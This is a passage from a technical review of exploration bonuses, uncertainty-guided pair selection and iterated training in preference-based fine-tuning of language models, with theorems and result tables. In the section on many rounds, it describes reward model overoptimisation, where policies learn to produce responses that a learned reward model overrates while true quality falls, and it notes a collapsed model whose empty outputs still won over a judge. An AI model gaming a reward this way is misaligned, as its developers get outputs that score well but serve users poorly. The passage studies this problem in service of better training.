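multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, R and log T. Here k and τ describe how well π0 agrees with the raters. If the odds that raters prefer one response to another are at least τ to 1, π0 must give the preferred one at least 1/k of the other's probability. With k = 10,000 and β = 0.1, k^β is only 2.5. The price is slightly faster growth in T, with an exponent of 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1 instead of ½. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must pay something like this.

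The theorem covers a single prompt and treats responses as unrelated. Text has so many possible responses that even a bound polynomial in their number is too large to be useful. The sampler's design is promising, but it does not yet have a useful guarantee for language models.

### The exponential cost of one-sided labels

XPO's theorem removes the exponential dependence on 1/β but keeps the factor e^(2R). Like κ in the earlier guarantees, this factor appears because a near-certain Bradley-Terry label carries little information about the size of a reward gap. The number of labels grows with the square of this factor, e^(4R). If raters prefer one response 99% of the time, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6. With R equal to that gap, e^(4R) is about 96 million.

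*Exploratory Preference Optimization* describes this dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disproves this with SE-POPO, the first algorithm whose guarantee avoids the dependence. The paper notes that in practice one response is often clearly better than another, so the older bounds soon become meaningless. It also argues that the older algorithms are themselves inefficient in this case, so better proofs wouldn't fix the problem. Li and Yan's second example supports this for samplers that always pair the current policy with π0.

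The new approach changes what counts as regret. As Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, preference regret adds up

P(a* beats ã) − P(a beats ã)

over the rounds, where a* comes from the target, a from the current policy and ã from the second sampler. The bonus is likewise an estimated win rate against the second sampler. A win rate can't exceed 1, so it hardly matters whether a gap is 5 or 10, which correspond to win rates of 99.3% and 99.995%.

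A policy can have low preference regret simply because its opponent is weak. In Li and Yan's second example, a policy that splits its responses between the two good answers has almost no preference regret against π0, because both answers beat π0 nearly every time. The second sampler therefore has to improve along with the learner. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm uses a copy of the current policy as the second sampler and updates the copy at regular intervals.

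### A bonus based on past comparisons

Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier bonuses are hard to estimate from limited data, so a policy may give up too soon on responses that it has barely tested. Their method, DEPO, measures how well past pairs cover a new one. It describes each response by averaging the reference model's internal activations and compressing them to 512 numbers. For a pair with feature difference ψ, the uncertainty is

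b = γ_t·√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where V is built from the feature differences of past pairs, like the matrix in Xiong and colleagues' enhancer, and γ_t sets the scale.

In theory, b is added to the estimated reward gap inside the win-rate bonus. But in the practical loss, the pairs are already fixed, so b only changes how strongly each pair affects the update. With the default settings, b is about 0.02 for a typical pair and changes that pair's weight in the bonus by at most 2%, which seems too small to explain large differences in results.

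The theorem is also weaker than it looks. Without further assumptions, the exploration part of the preference regret grows as d·√T, where d is the number of features. If the pairs vary by at least γ in every direction of feature space, the bound becomes √(dT/γ) plus a term that doesn't grow with T. But the feature differences have length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d, and the second bound is no better than the first, apart from logarithmic factors. Both bounds also contain a factor that is exponential in the size of the reward weights, which preference regret was meant to avoid.

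### Gains over plain on-policy sampling

All the language-model experiments on these bonuses use automatic labels. In the XPO experiment, an 8-billion-parameter preference model labelled pairs from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B over three rounds. The current policy generated both responses in each pair, for both XPO and the DPO baseline, so the experiment tests the bonus without the pairing that the theorem requires. The bonus's weight α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third.

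Li and colleagues started from the same Llama model and from Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, and used another 8-billion-parameter reward model as both labeller and judge. Zhang and colleagues used the same Llama model and a third reward model. They also tested POPO, the win-rate-bonus method from the work on exp(R). Each row below gives win rates after three rounds. On held-out prompts, the opponent is the starting model.

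| Test | On-policy DPO (%) | SELM | XPO | VPO | POPO | The paper's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploratory Preference Optimization*: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.3 | – | 29.4 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues: Mistral, held-out prompts | 78.4 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 78.6 | – | 79.7 to 81.0 |
| Li and colleagues: Llama, held-out prompts | 73.1 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 71.6 | – | 74.3 to 75.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Llama, held-out prompts | 72.5 | – | 72.9 | – | 73.2 | 74.1 |
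| Zhang and colleagues: Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.1 | – | 38.2 | – | 40.1 | 41.6 |

XPO beats plain on-policy DPO in four of the five rows, but never by more than 2.1 points. SELM and VPO each beat it in one test and lose to it in the other. According to the XPO paper, a different random seed can change a win rate by 3 to 4 points, so none of these differences is convincing. XPO's lead on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, is unconvincing for the same reason, at 27.2 against 24.9. After the first round, XPO was behind on both chat benchmarks.

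Only the AlpacaEval gains of POPO and DEPO, at 4.0 and 5.4 points, reach or exceed that range, and on held-out prompts the same methods gained 0.7 and 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues report error margins of around 0.6 points, far below the variation between seeds in the XPO paper. Their own results also seem noisier than that. DEPO's average reward on AlpacaEval prompts is 0.66 in the main comparison but 0.21 in the test of samplers, apparently with the same settings. That gap is much larger than the differences between DEPO's main result and those of XPO (0.64) and POPO (0.60). Doubling the weight of the bonus also cut DEPO's held-out win rate to 72.4%, level with plain DPO.

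In the test of samplers, DEPO's average reward fell from 0.21 to −2.63 when the previous policy and π0 generated one response each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns little from such pairs because they are too easy. XPO's proof uses a fixed second policy, but in this test sampling from one produced worse training data.

Li and colleagues also tried the uncorrected bonus. With the two other penalties, it did worse than no bonus in three of four tests, as their analysis predicts. Their own bonus made the policy generate more responses that π0 rarely generates, but the share of distinct word pairs in its output rose only from 27.0% to at most 27.4%.

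The bonus should help most when good answers are rare, and one experiment tests this directly. Li and colleagues took a set of mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000. An automatic checker supplied the labels. They then measured how often each trained model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts:

| Training | MATH-500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
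|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| With the General Exploratory Bonus (three versions) | 92.8 to 93.0 | 64.6 to 65.8 | 28.2 to 29.5 |

These are the most encouraging results for exploration bonuses, although they have no error bars. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds also favours a policy that varies its attempts, so a user who asks only once might benefit less. In Zhang and colleagues' programming test, where the labels came from running the code, DEPO beat DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems and 4.3 on medium ones, but by only 1.0 on hard ones, where exploration ought to matter most.

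## Choosing which sampled pairs to label

Training with an exploration bonus changes which responses the policy writes. A developer can instead keep the policy unchanged, generate many more responses than they can afford to label, and choose which ones to compare. This two-stage sampler draws N candidates for each prompt, and a selection rule then either picks two for raters to compare or skips the prompt.

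Selection changes the effective sampling policy, meaning the distribution of responses that raters see. In the three-response example, about 20 of 1,000 pairs drawn directly from π0 compare C with another response. If the developer draws 16 candidates per prompt and the rule picks C whenever it appears, that number rises to about 149, and with 100 candidates it rises to about 634.

A selection rule can only pick responses that are among the candidates. A response with probability p appears in a pool of N with probability at most Np, compared with about 2p for an ordinary pair, so selection makes a rare response at most about N/2 times more common in the labelled data. If the policy generates a response once in a million attempts, pools of 100 candidates will contain it about once per batch of 10,000 prompts, while ordinary pairs will contain it about once every fifty batches. Selection therefore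 saves labels, but the developer still has to generate about a million responses to find the rare one.

The rules in this section are mostly meant to find pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, whereas best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring candidates.

### Estimating uncertainty about rewards

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Developers usually address this with an ensemble. They attach several small networks, called heads, to one language model and train them all on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. The heads' scores converge for responses like those in the data but still differ for others. The average score serves as the reward estimate, and the standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove.

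An epistemic neural network generalises this idea. Its reward r(a|z) depends on a random index z as well as the response a, so each value of z gives one plausible reward function. In an ensemble, z is the number of the head.

Heads trained on the same data tend to converge, so developers penalise each one for moving away from its own starting weights. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, so one head might score everything 10 points higher than another without disagreeing about any pair. A second penalty keeps each head's scores centred on zero, so that these offsets don't affect the standard deviation.

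*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating this uncertainty. It counts a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges for the two responses' rewards don't overlap, and ranks a method highly if many of its correct predictions and few of its wrong ones are confident. The size and initialization of the underlying language model mattered most. Most earlier projects had started from a general language model and would probably have done better with one already trained to score responses.

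### From uncertainty to a choice of pair

Let p_z be the probability that a beats b according to head z, and p̄ the average over the heads. The variance of the label splits into two parts:

p̄(1−p̄) = average of p_z(1−p_z) + variance of p_z.

The average on the right is noise that would remain even if the rewards were known exactly. The variance of p_z measures disagreement between heads, which a label can help resolve. If every head predicts 50%, the label is as unpredictable as possible, with a total variance of 0.25, but it can't show which head is right. If half the heads predict 10% and half predict 90%, the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from disagreement.

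The infomax rule picks the pair with the largest disagreement between heads. A more exact measure of the expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the heads' predictions. It is zero when every head predicts 50% and 0.37 nats when the heads split evenly between 10% and 90%, so both measures favour the pair on which the heads disagree.

Double Thompson sampling is more selective. It picks one head at random and takes the candidate that head scores highest, then draws further heads until one scores a different candidate highest. Each response is therefore the best candidate under some plausible reward function.

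Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, and the ensemble has three heads. All three give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, but they give C rewards of −1, 0.5 and 3. The variance of the predicted win probability is zero for A against B, 0.12 for A against C and 0.15 for B against C, so infomax compares B with C. Double Thompson sampling chooses the same pair, because two heads rank B first and the other ranks C first. Random selection would compare A with B a third of the time, and those labels would not help determine which head is right, because all three predict the same win probability for that pair.

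Infomax and double Thompson sampling choose different pairs when the uncertainty concerns bad responses. Infomax will use labels to determine which of two poor answers is worse, whereas double Thompson sampling selects neither once no head ranks either first.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative comparisons can be hard for people to judge, and that a batch needs variety to avoid redundant questions. None of the experiments below used human raters, so they don't measure either problem.

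### Selection with a fixed policy

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested these rules without training the policy. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and the rule being tested selected two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro replaced the human raters, sampling its labels from the Bradley-Terry model. The learner updated its own, much smaller reward model after every 32 labels.

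To evaluate a rule, they used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses and measured how often the simulated rater preferred it to a single response from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than random pairs to reach high win rates. It also beat infomax and the best rule they found that used only a single reward estimate, so both the uncertainty estimate and how it was used mattered.

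The best-of-100 test suits double Thompson sampling particularly well because it depends on ranking the top few candidates correctly, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on those candidates.

### Updating the policy as labels arrive

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended this work to a policy that changes during training. They started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters, again with Bradley-Terry noise. They compared four algorithms:

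| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | Random two of 16 candidates |
| Information-directed | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the largest disagreement |

The information-directed version uses 100 heads, which together increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each head adds a trainable network to a fixed random one, which keeps the heads diverse. The algorithm computes the variance of the predicted win probability across the heads for every pair of the 16 candidates, then sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulated rater.

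After each batch of 64 labels, the algorithm first updates the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and then updates the policy. For a response a compared with b, the policy moves in the direction

(p − ½ + ε)·∇log π(a) − β·∇KL(π̄‖π),

where p is the reward model's probability that a beats b, and π̄ is a moving average of recent policies. Every pair enters in both orders, so the update raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the other. The small constant ε, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, slightly raises both. Without it, online training improved for a while and then got sharply worse.

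The penalty here keeps the policy close to its recent versions rather than to π0, so the policy can drift far from π0 over time. The target policy π* in the earlier theory assumes a fixed reference, so the theory's guarantees don't apply directly.

Most pairs in the policy update have no label from the rater. For the prompts just labelled, the policy also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 candidates. It then trains on 64 further prompts using only the reward model's scores. One label can therefore influence the policy through many responses that no rater sees.

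With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched the win rate that the offline version reached with 200,000. Some of this more than tenfold reduction in labels comes from online training and would occur even with random pairs, because the offline version never samples from an improved policy. Comparing the information-directed version with the online version isolates the effect of selection. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty-guided selection each bring large gains.

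Their examples suggest that selection helps partly because a random draw from a fairly consistent policy will often produce two responses that give the same answer, which makes the pair useless to label. For a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral".

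The paper also projects a saving of 1,000 times, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. For the projection to hold, the number of offline labels needed must keep growing as roughly the 2.2nd power of the number of information-directed labels. The longest runs used 200,000 labels, so the offline curve has to stay accurate at 5,000 times that number. The formula also assumes that win rates approach 100% without levelling off sooner. The tenfold saving is a measurement, though with a simulated rater that also judged the results, while the thousandfold saving is a guess about a curve.

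### Choosing pairs with a large gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to responses from other models. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, wrote one response each. The researchers attached an ensemble of 20 heads to an existing reward model, used it to guide the choice of pair, and trained it on the new labels after every 64 prompts. A large Qwen model judged the chosen responses. The researchers then trained a student once on the finished dataset, using the same 8-billion-parameter model as Geng and colleagues.

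Two new rules, tested alongside infomax and double Thompson sampling, look for large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best candidate under one random draw of the rewards with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. In the example with three heads, with ranges of one standard deviation either side of the average, DeltaUCB would compare C with A rather than with B, because C might be better than A by as much as 2.9.

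The table gives the judge's average scores out of 5 for the selected responses, followed by the gains from training on them. The DPO column gives the average gain across four benchmarks, and the last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2 for a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

| Selection rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gain from DPO (points) | Gain for reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
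| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, by the judge | 4.9 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as designed, but paired them with each other, and the student learned less than from random pairs. Infomax mostly selected small, erratic models, whose quality was hard to predict. A student trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules was better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

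The earlier point that near-certain comparisons teach little applies to estimating rewards from noisy labels. Here the judge always prefers the response it scores higher, and the student also trains on the pairs, so a large contrast gives DPO a clear direction, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Their fixed pairing of two Qwen models did slightly better still with DPO and needed no judge, but it produced by far the worst reward model.

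The advantage for reward modelling is less certain. In five repeat runs, the two large-gap rules gained an average of 11.4 and 10.1 points with DPO, still far more than random pairs. For the reward model, their average gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as random pairs. The researchers had tuned the rules separately for the two uses, which may explain some of the drop. The choice of loss also matters. With SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, random pairs gained 16.6 points and double reversed Thompson sampling gained 18.1, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds.

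One further test shows how much depends on the pool. The researchers ran double reversed Thompson sampling on smaller sets of models and trained the student with DPO each time:

| Models in the pool | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |

With only large models, there were few poor responses to select, and the same rule lost most of its benefit. A mixed pool of ten kept most of the benefit and required generating only a third as many responses.

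### Sending only some prompts to the labeller

The rules so far label one pair for every prompt. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) also choose which prompts to label. For each prompt, the latest policy writes 20 candidates, and each of 20 heads selects one as the best. The disagreement score is the entropy of these selections, which is 0 if all the heads agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two candidates and 3.0 if they all choose differently. A standard statistical method then splits each batch of 128 prompts into two groups by score.

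Prompts on which the ensemble's heads disagree strongly go to the costly labeller. Each pair sent contains the response that a randomly chosen head scores highest and the candidate whose reward gap from that response is most uncertain. For the remaining prompts, the ensemble supplies a synthetic label for the pair whose predicted preference is most certain. The policy trains on both kinds of label with DPO, but the ensemble trains only on the costly ones, which keeps errors in its synthetic labels out of its own training data.

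The algorithm also drops pairs for which the typical head predicts a probability close to 50%. This helps because vote entropy can be high even when no head predicts a real difference between the two responses, as with two equally good paraphrases.

The costly labels came from a reward model, which always picked the higher-scoring response. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of costly labels in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble and some synthetic labels but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement.

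| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did better than online DPO with about half as many costly labels. Its win rate was convincingly higher than SEA's only for the Qwen model, but it used 30 to 40% fewer labels than SEA in every case. The 8-billion-parameter results come from a single run, and on Arena-Hard the final models of that size scored too close to each other, and to the starting model, to tell apart.

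Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the same share of prompts for the labeller at random. On the smaller Llama model, averaged over three runs, AERO had a higher win rate than random selection at every label budget, so disagreement identifies prompts where a costly label helps more. The synthetic labels matched the costly labeller's on only 76.4% of 6,381 pairs.

The method for splitting each batch seems to use more labels than it needs. In single runs on the same model, labeling only the 15% of prompts with the highest disagreement gave a win rate of 66.2% over the starting model after 10,400 labels. Labeling 65% gave 66.8% after 39,800 labels, which is at most a trivial improvement for nearly four times as many labels.

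Generating and scoring 20 candidates takes extra compute. On that model, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours over three runs, compared with 67 for online DPO. The extra compute is worthwhile if people supply the labels, but questionable if the labels come from a reward model that takes little compute to run.

### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO and found little benefit. All runs drew candidates from the current policy and had the same labelling and training budget, so only the selection rule differed. The experiments used four starting models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. In each setting, the automatic judge that labelled the pairs also measured the win rate over the starting model.

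The active rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(a) over the sampled responses. It then keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, β·log(π/π0). The alternative picks pairs at random.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings, though many of the differences are within the variation over three seeds:

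| Judge | Settings | Random ahead | Active ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model) | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork (a strong reward model) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver (a safety reward model) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Under the GPT-5 judges, active selection did worse than random selection. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, random pairs gave a win rate of 85.1% and active selection 66.4%. On general instructions with Qwen2.5-7B and the full GPT-5 as judge, random pairs gave 54.7% and active selection 49.0%, so the policy trained on actively selected pairs was no better than the model it started from.

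Oh and colleagues see stability as one possible benefit of active selection. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with the two weaker judges, random selection lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left them almost unchanged. But on general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, the Llama model collapsed under active selection, losing 9 points on average. With three seeds per setting, a single failed run can produce differences like these.

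The paper also stresses that active selection made each cycle of querying and updating take 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. For a developer using human raters, three extra minutes per cycle on one GPU would matter much less than the cost of the labels.

### Explaining the conflict

The most obvious difference is that Oh and colleagues' rule, though called uncertainty-based, does not estimate uncertainty about the reward. At the start of training, the policy equals π0, so every implicit reward gap is zero and the choice of pair is arbitrary. Later, the pairs with the largest gaps are those about which the policy is already most confident. That confidence may also be misplaced, since the implicit rewards of Tang and colleagues' online policies predicted preferences in the original dataset poorly. The entropy step, as written, sums over all the tokens in a response, so it favours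 prompts with long answers.

This makes the negative result weak evidence against ensembles. But a better estimate isn't enough by itself to outperform random selection. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, infomax and double Thompson sampling used an ensemble built on a strong reward model and still did worse than random pairs when the student trained with DPO.

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of the starting model. They argue that a modern model already writes varied, sensible responses, so random pairs from it are informative enough. The other experiments don't fit this explanation well. Asghari and colleagues reported large gains with a 9-billion-parameter model, which is larger than any model Oh and colleagues tested, and AERO's lead over online DPO was no smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Whether selection still helps with much larger models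 is untested.

A small *label budget* doesn't rule out a benefit from selection. Oh and colleagues' settings imply about 10,000 labelled pairs per run. The large-gap rules were already far ahead of random pairs at that size, and AERO's run with 10,400 labels did about as well as its longer ones.

The *judge* clearly affects the results, but this does not make a case for active selection. Active selection's wins under the Beaver judge are hard to trust because that judge could rate a broken model highly. In one run with Gemma-2B, every sampled response was empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70%. Random selection won every time under the strongest judges. Asghari and colleagues also used one reward model for both labelling and evaluation, so their gains need an independent check like the one AlpacaEval provided for AERO.

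Whether the learner keeps a reward model explains more of the pattern. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' work, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and AERO, labels train a separate reward model, which then judges many responses that the labeller never sees. A label that corrects the reward model improves those judgements, so it makes sense to choose pairs whose labels will be informative. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a label affects the policy only through DPO on that one pair. The same is true of the student in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the ensemble chooses the pairs but never trains the student. In both cases, the pair itself has to be good training material, and an uncertain comparison between two similar responses often isn't.

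Infomax fits this account, since in *ActiveUltraFeedback* it did worse than random pairs for DPO but slightly better for training a reward model. Double Thompson sampling fits less well, because it did worse than random pairs for both. A direct test would use the same candidates, selection rules and labels to train one policy with DPO on the selected pairs alone and another through a reward model. None of these papers reports that test.

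## What can go wrong over many rounds

In iterative training, earlier labels have usually shaped the policy that generates the responses, whichever rule picks the pairs. This creates a feedback loop in which each policy determines the comparisons the developer collects, and those comparisons determine the next policy. The loop can steadily improve coverage, but it can also preserve or magnify mistakes.

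### Which mistakes the loop corrects

If β is 0.1, an error of 1 in the estimated reward of a response changes the odds that the policy generates that response by a factor of exp(1/β) = e^10, or about 22,000.

If the developer overrates a response that the target policy would write once in 1,000 attempts, the next policy writes it 96% of the time. About 830 of the next 10,000 pairs then compare it with a different response, so the raters can mark it down. If the developer underrates a response that the target policy would write once in ten attempts, the next policy writes it about once in 200,000. Only about one in ten batches of 10,000 pairs will contain it, so without an exploration bonus the mistake can last for many rounds.

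Responses that the reward model overrates cause overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward falls. Training a policy to earn high scores leads it to produce these responses, and reward models are least reliable on high-scoring responses because their training data contains few of them. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses helps because the new data includes the overrated responses that the policy has learned to produce.

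New labels correct the reward model's errors but not the raters'. Ziegler and colleagues' raters liked summaries that copied whole sentences, so new labels reinforced the copying.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this correction works. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against 70-million-parameter reward models, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

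The experiments used a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.0001, which hardly restrained the policy, so the policy's KL divergence from the starting model could exceed 200. This makes overoptimisation easy to observe, but the problem would probably be less severe with a stronger penalty.

In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same divergences, as long as each round's policy started from the original model. The gap between the learned and gold scores shrank in every round, mostly in the first three, and a small gap remained after the fourth. These averages understate the problem, because when Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, the two moved apart again in every round once the policy was far enough from its training data.

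One version of the experiment nearly isolates the benefit of fresh responses. Its reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs, as many as in the first round, and the policy again started from the original model. The fourth round still avoided the collapse, so the improvement didn't depend on giving the reward model more labels.

### Keeping old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on the newest batch alone, on all the batches pooled, and on a fixed-size sample drawn from all of them. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. The fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the newest batch alone, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from the larger amount of data, and little from the variety of policies that generated it.

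All three approaches require the same number of labels. A developer who pays human raters has little reason to discard any, since doing so saves money only on training the reward model.

Discarding old comparisons can also make a policy lose what it learned from them. In the three-response example, the target policy for β = 0.25 writes C 99.6% of the time. If it generates a batch of 100 pairs, there is about an even chance that every pair compares a response with itself. If that happens and the developer restarts DPO from π0 with only that batch, training leaves π0 unchanged, and the policy again writes A 90% of the time. Keeping the earlier comparisons, which showed that A was poor, would have prevented this.

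Another option is to combine the reward models themselves. The experiment tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking their lowest score, and averaging their weights. With 70 million parameters, none of these was clearly better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. The ranking of these methods could easily change again for reward models with billions of parameters.

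### Where each round's policy starts

Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. This removes bad behaviors the policy learned in earlier rounds, and the labels that revealed them stay in the data.

When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its output had also become less varied, which left it less able to change. Runs that combined the data in the same way but restarted from the original model improved in every round.

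The compromise was to start each round from weights interpolated between those of the previous round's starting model and those of the policy trained from it. These runs improved steadily but did not catch up with the restarted ones, and interpolation could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. It worked better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might eventually match or overtake restarting, which limits how far the policy can improve because every round begins from the same model.

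Continuing from the latest policy isn't always harmful. In Kim and colleagues' summarisation runs, with β at 0.1, on-policy DPO continued from the latest policy for five rounds and kept improving. The danger is continuing from a policy that has already overoptimised, so a developer who uses this approach needs to stop each round before that happens.

No theorem guarantees that the loop converges. Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. A reward model is stable in this sense if training a policy on it, and then retraining the reward model on that policy's responses, returns the same reward model. The known convergence result requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's responses. For the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, changing every reward by at most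 ε changes each probability by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). With ε = 0.01, this factor is about 1.2 at β = 0.1, but at the experiment's β of 0.0001 it is exp(200), which is too large to be a useful bound.

### When the sampling policy changes the answer

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the sampling policy affects how fast DPO learns, but with unlimited labels DPO reaches the same target from any sampling policy that gives every response some probability. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this holds only for Bradley-Terry preferences. For any other preferences, different sampling policies can lead to different results, even with unlimited labels.

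DPO adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted average win rate against the sampling policy's responses equals its true one. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, one set of rewards fits every pair. Otherwise no set does, and DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the sampling policy produces most often.

Chen and colleagues mainly analyse identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a simpler exact solution:

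π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(w(a)/β).

Here w(a) is the average win rate of response a against the sampling policy, and π_ref is the reference policy for that round.

Suppose response X beats responses Y and Z 55% of the time each, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. If the sampling policy generates all three equally often, Y has a higher average win rate than X, 63% against 53%, because it beats Z so often, even though X beats Y head-to-head. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that also gives the three equal probability, the learned policy generates Y 71% of the time and X 26%.

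On-policy sampling helps here. The learned policy rarely writes Z, so if it generates the next batch, X's average win rate is 54% and Y's is 50%. The next policy then writes X 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampling policy makes IPO rank it first, such as one that mostly writes that response.

They also show that for some preferences without cycles, no sampling policy puts every response in the right order. Every sampling policy gives the right order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition.

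### Preferences that go round in circles

Repeated rounds can fail to converge if preferences are cyclic. To study this, Chen and colleagues vary two settings. The first, λ, is the fraction of responses that come from the current policy, π_t; the rest come from a fixed policy. The second, α, controls the reference policy, which is proportional to π_t^α·π0^(1−α). The reference policy stays at π0 if α is 0 and equals the current policy if α is 1. Every update is exact, as if labels were unlimited.

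Now suppose that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 80% of the time. The natural outcome is for the policy to write each a third of the time. The table shows what happens under IPO if the first policy slightly favours X. Here β = 0.1, sampling is fully on-policy, and the fixed reference policy gives all three equal probability.

| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
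| 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The policy ends up shifting, round after round, toward whichever response beats the one it currently produces most often. Each new policy improves on the previous one, so the problem isn't visible in any single round.

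Close to the equal split, each round multiplies the policy's distance from it by

√(α² + a²λ²/(3β²)),

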